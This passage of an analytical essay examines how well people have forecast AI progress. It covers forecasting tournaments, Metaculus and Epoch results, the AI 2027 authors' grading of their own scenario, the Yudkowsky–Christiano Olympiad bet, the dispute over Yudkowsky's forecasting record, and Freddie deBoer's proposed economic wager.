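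The institute also wanted to know whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about humanity's survival, since nobody can wait until 2100 to find out who was right. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This may partly be because the scores so far cover only thirty-eight questions, which gives a noisy ranking of individuals that would hide a real correlation. Even so, for now a good short-run record gives no guidance about whose estimate of the risk from AI to believe.

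More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only a handful of experts answered.

### Have AI forecasters improved?

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they badly underestimated progress, and did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. It also reports that experts were further off than the forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by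 the policy research organisation RAND, reverses that order. It reports that superforecasters missed by the widest margins and that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. The RAND account fits the 2022 tournament better.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found no sign of overall bias. Users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts were not especially accurate, despite the prize money. On a logarithmic score where chance earns 0 and higher is better, they averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all questions of that type on the site.

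By 2025 the benchmark forecasts had become quite good, at least among enthusiasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Their worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The improvement doesn't show that forecasters learned from earlier scores, because the respondents were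 mostly different people, who had chosen to answer a survey about fast AI progress.

Questioning the same forecasters repeatedly could show directly whether they learn. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast AI's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,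 so progress that both groups had expected to take eight months was nearly complete in under three weeks.

The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about AI. In 2022 they had been more sceptical than the experts, but they now expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. In the nine months since the panel's first round, they had also raised their estimate of how important AI would be by 2040 more than the experts had. The panel's results don't show whether they changed their minds because of their poor scores or because of what AI could visibly do by 2026.

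The panel's longest-range question is hard to score. It asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists (the experts' median answer was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100), so it is partly a forecast of the panelists' future opinions. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error involving a question framed this way.

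Summaries can also make careful forecasts sound more exciting than they were. In February 2026 the panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for its forecasters' views and that the full report differed greatly from the institute's blog post.

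### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Neither scoring rule applies easily to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, because it mostly describes events without saying how likely each one is. It covers, a few months at a time, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. A story like this can feel more probable than it should. When Tetlock asked experts about the break-up of Canada and divided the question into many detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes.

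The scenario does contain many numbers, however, and the AI Futures Project later checked them. In February 2026 it estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July it revised this to about 75%. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue was much better, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

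Unlike Kurzweil, these forecasters gave themselves a mediocre mark and published a spreadsheet that lets others check it. But the results depend heavily on small choices they made in grading themselves. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, though they considered these worse measures. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of their forecasting model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The second figure is the relevant one for readers who relied on the published graph.

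The latest grading, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), is even more favorable, putting reality at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Its authors had by then dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, a group that includes the SWE-bench miss. Replacing out-of-date measurements is defensible, but it makes the new figure hard to compare with the old one. For their worst miss, on how much the public worries about AI, they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

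A single speed such as "75% as fast" also can't describe events that took a different course from the forecast. For example, the scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and its authors acknowledge that this seems not to have happened.

After this check, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his estimate for the automation of programming only one month earlier to account for the 75% figure.

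### RAND's proposal

Sarma and colleagues, like everyone else who wants to judge AI timelines, cannot rely on anyone's track record of predicting AGI, because it will happen once, if at all. Forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may not be on vaguer questions about events decades away. Sarma and colleagues' review also shows how long an unchecked error can last, since it repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, ten years after Grace corrected it. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers checked the facts.

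The same doubt about whether skill carries over applies to AI forecasters, which are now close to the best humans on short-run questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander describes buying a forecast from one for $8 and getting it in five minutes. He then asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, a cause his own movement was funding. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He concluded that they were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that this was the first time their forecasts had seriously challenged his worldview. He may well be right, because nobody has scored them on questions like that one.

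To get at least some evidence, Sarma and colleagues proposed in an April 2026 RAND paper that frequent tournaments be held on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. They also called for research on how to use those records to weight people's longer-range predictions. Chang and colleagues thought scores were most useful over that same 6 to 24 month range, and results would arrive soon enough for forecasters to learn from them. The weighting looks much harder, since the 2022 tournament showed no relation between short-run accuracy and long-run views, and Sarma and colleagues call it an open problem. Such tournaments could also settle what Chang and colleagues' control group could not, if the organisers withheld scores until the end from a randomly chosen half of the entrants.

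## Public registers, bets and Yudkowsky's own record

Tournaments need an organiser, but forecasters can also volunteer to be checked. The science fiction writer David Brin called for a predictions registry, where anyone could look up what a pundit had said and whether it came true. Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation opened in 2002, comes close to this. People post predictions under their own names and argue for them, others can stake money against them, and the winnings go to charity. In the first bet, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human.

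PredictionBook, a website from 2009, requires less of its users. They enter a statement, a probability and a due date, and the site later shows how well calibrated they were. The writer Gwern Branwen logged more than a thousand predictions there and found that few people care about such records, and that most beliefs are hard to state in a form that anyone could check. The lack of interest favours Hanson's explanation over Yudkowsky's, since pundits did not rush to use a free site that keeps a permanent record of predictions.

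When LessWrong reran the 2007 post, readers urged prediction markets instead, since traders have something to lose. But markets have trouble with distant dates, and futurists often predict things that are decades away. On the play-money site Manifold, one trader thought a question due to resolve almost four years later was badly mispriced, but complained that betting on it would mostly lock up his money.

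### What a bet reveals

The odds that people accept are evidence of what they believe. Someone who stakes *a* dollars to win *b* gains on average only if the chance of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), so accepting an even bet implies that they think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. One reader of Jotto999's post, discussed below, found two of Yudkowsky's bets in a LessWrong registry, both of which he lost. One was at even odds, and in the other he risked 1 to win 20. The second bet makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above about 5%, so losing it is little evidence of bad judgment.

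Writing a bet also forces people to state their claims precisely. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes his disagreement with Karnofsky about whether AI will transform the economy. He then calls that description "vague poetry" and gives the bet's literal terms, which run to the end of 2044.

None of this works for human extinction. A person who bets on extinction can win only if nobody is left to pay, so no odds make the bet worthwhile. Scoring has the same problem, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction as correct.

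In a bet on the end of the world, the optimist usually pays first, because the pessimist could not collect afterwards. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because it is also a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If the loan is ignored, accepting these terms implies a probability of doom of 50% or more. But somebody willing to borrow at 3% above inflation would accept them if he put the probability at 27%, and somebody willing to borrow at 5.5% would accept them even if he were certain that the world would survive.

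### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to transform the world through fairly smooth trends. Yudkowsky expects business roughly as usual until the world suddenly starts to end. In November 2021 Christiano, frustrated at hearing that people like him kept being surprised by events, offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. They struggled to find a checkable prediction they disagreed on, which had been Branwen's difficulty too. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, and that he cared much less than Christiano about quantities such as investment in Intel.

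They eventually found the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal there by 2025, under the rules of a proposed challenge. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%, and later said he had doubled a number that someone had handed him. Christiano started at under 4%, then moved to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

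Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could take gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. They staked no money. The winner would get "epistemic credit", measured by comparing the probabilities the two had given to whatever happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, so an observer who had trusted them equally would now give him twice the weight.
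- If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about 1.1 times the weight.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disagreed about whether these terms allowed a newer model to win the bet for Yudkowsky by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano answered that by then only the 2025 Olympiad counted. Another comment on Manifold, evidently also his, attributed the confusion to the original conversation, in which both men had at some point said "end of 2025".

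In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

Yudkowsky won, but one bit is not much evidence. If one of the two men's probabilities were exactly right, it would take roughly 90 to 100 independent bets like this one, on average, before the results favoured that man by 20 to 1. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. The AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a successful prediction, but he also thought a gold medal was unlikely, giving it about one chance in six. His probability was closer to the outcome than Christiano's, and closer than those of the superforecasters and experts who answered a similar question in 2022.

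The contest was also a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. By bad luck, those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the contest had included one fewer of the easier problems, Christiano would have won, even though AI would have been just as capable.

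### Why Yudkowsky won't name a year

Yudkowsky gave a number for the Olympiad, but he avoids giving one for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In late 2021 he wrote that he considered "naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that probabilities put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he relied on them. He also said thinking about AI timelines was bad for his mental health, and worried that other people might cope even worse. He acknowledged, though, that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median estimate well before 2050.

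Yudkowsky did not have this reluctance when he was younger. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. Two years later his institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Christiano, who takes Yudkowsky seriously on many other points, calls the predictions from before 2002 "insane".

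Yudkowsky has kept to the later policy. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods as easy to predict and its timing as hard to predict.

### The dispute over his track record

In April and May 2022, the Metaculus forecast for an early form of general AI twice moved several years closer. Yudkowsky commented on Twitter that a good reasoner spends his life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The principle is sound, because a forecaster who expects to shorten his estimate next year should shorten it now. A well-made forecast therefore shouldn't move in a direction that anyone can predict.

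Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was mocking people who had published their forecasts when he had not published his own. Jotto999, a Metaculus user with predictions on more than 1,100 questions, compared him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that predictions count as a track record only if they are registered in advance, clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck.

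Jotto999's post originally said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, replied that the quotations didn't show this. Yudkowsky had said that he reasoned better than Metaculus about AI, not that he had a better record, and Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky would have to be delusional to claim a better record. Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". The correction was fair, but most of the complaint still held, and Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself.

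Yudkowsky's reply strengthened the complaint. He said he had implicitly predicted another shift by asking, in his April tweet, what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, and he claimed the May shift as a successful prediction. One reader answered that if the forecast had not moved, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another put the chance of a five-year shift at some point in the next three years at 80%. The forecast later went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, then back to March 2038. A seven-year move in the wrong direction within about two months is hard to reconcile with excruciating predictability.

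One forecaster also gave a sensible reason for the May shift. The question required a single system to handle language tasks and a video game, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. After Google DeepMind announced Gato, which did roughly that, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had learned something about what laboratories were willing to build that no one had learned in advance from Yudkowsky's general view of AI.

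Yudkowsky had also said that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had supported him more than Hanson. The debate was partly about whether a small AI project could improve its system so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The comments on Jotto999's post show that the verdict depends heavily on which claims one counts. Hanson had expected AI to learn from CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But Christiano noted that AI had become a field of billion-dollar projects, which made a takeover by nine people look even less likely than in 2008. He thought Yudkowsky came out ahead overall, though not on everything.

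Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a broader criticism in June 2022. Some people were adopting Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk from AI because they trusted his judgment, and Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's past predictions were a reason to trust it less. He called the record "at best fairly mixed" and saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, including the nanotechnology forecast. He said that he had picked examples that looked bad. Such examples show that Yudkowsky can be badly wrong, but not how often. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not supported his thesis well enough.

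Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accused Jotto999 of a double standard for refusing to count Yudkowsky's informal successes as a track record and then promoting Garfinkel's list of informal failures. Jotto999 answered that when someone without a scored record suggests he has been anticipating events well, it is fair to mention what he seems to have got wrong. That is a reasonable reply to boasting, but by Jotto999's own four requirements, neither the successes nor the failures can show how accurate Yudkowsky is.

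Bensinger also thought that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on general AI to trust. He made an exception for anyone who proved amazingly good at these forecasts, since he and Yudkowsky believe that progress on benchmarks is very hard to predict. The 2022 tournament gives his view some support, because it found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. But it doesn't show that the remaining evidence is reliable. Most of that evidence consists of arguments, which people judge partly by whether they already agree with them.

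### Does his refusal fit the 2007 post?

A defender could say that Yudkowsky took his own advice. The date is the part of a prediction that sells best, as "six months" and "3-5 years" did, and he declines to give one. He tried naming years when he was young, with bad results. If the evidence can't settle when AI will arrive, a precise answer would mislead the people most inclined to rely on it. One commenter added that a date could only hurt him, because if he were right everyone would be dead, and if he were wrong by five years his opponents would use the miss to discredit the warning.

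On the other side, Yudkowsky's 2007 post criticizes forecasters who lose nothing when the outcome is known, and a prediction of doom with no date can't be proved wrong while anyone is alive. It still provides the "delicious horror" and gets its maker attention. The concern for other people's mental health is also hard to reconcile with an April 2022 post, half presented as an April Fool's joke, in which he told readers that humanity was very unlikely to survive.

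The defence justifies refusing to name a single year, but not refusing to give a probability distribution. Jotto999 wasn't asking for a precise date, and pointed out that a very uncertain forecaster can give a wide range. A forecast such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 would make a dull headline, but people could start scoring it within a few years. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his beliefs may not reduce to a distribution he could honestly write down. The Olympiad bet is weak evidence against this, since he produced 16% with hardly any effort and it beat more careful estimates. Refusing to name a year seems consistent with the 2007 post, but mocking other people's published distributions while withholding his own is the kind of behaviour the post criticised.

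### Freddie deBoer's wager

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. He wanted to test whether people who predict upheaval believe what they say. He based the bet on economic statistics because terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly", as he wrote in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*.

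Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists all seventeen conditions, and deBoer loses if any one of them fails. They include:

| Measure | DeBoer needs |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No higher than 18% |
| Real GDP, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
| Labour productivity growth | At most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
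| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Employment in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing combined | Down by no more than 45% |
| Any single official occupational category | Loses less than half its jobs |

Many readers thought these limits absurdly wide, since deBoer could win even after severe economic disruption. A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer, explained that unemployment had reached about 15% only five or so years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he didn't want to lose because of some other catastrophe. The occupational condition is much riskier for him. If "category" covers narrow occupations, he could lose because translators or some other small group lost half their jobs, even if the rest of the economy changed little. One trader refused to bet for this reason.

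Kling and the Manifold traders both put deBoer's chance of winning at about 60%. If the seventeen conditions were independent, an average failure risk of only 3% on each would be enough to lower his chance to that level, though in practice many would fail together.

TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that Alexander balked and proposed ten years instead of three. The summary isn't very reliable, since it places the 15% unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis, when the American rate peaked at about 10%. But the counter-offer would fit what Alexander has said elsewhere. His *My AI Opinions* (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Interpolating between those figures gives about 29% by February 2029 and 53% by February 2036. Employers would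 also need time to respond to AGI before it affected the unemployment statistics.

So even if Alexander believes everything he says about AI, he should have turned down a three-year bet at even odds, though he could reasonably have considered a ten-year one. His refusal would have suggested that he doubted his own claims only if he had said that upheaval by 2029 was more likely than not, or if deBoer had offered him much better odds. A win for deBoer wouldn't settle their disagreement either. Kling expects deBoer to win over three years, but also expects many or all of his benchmarks to fall within six or eight.
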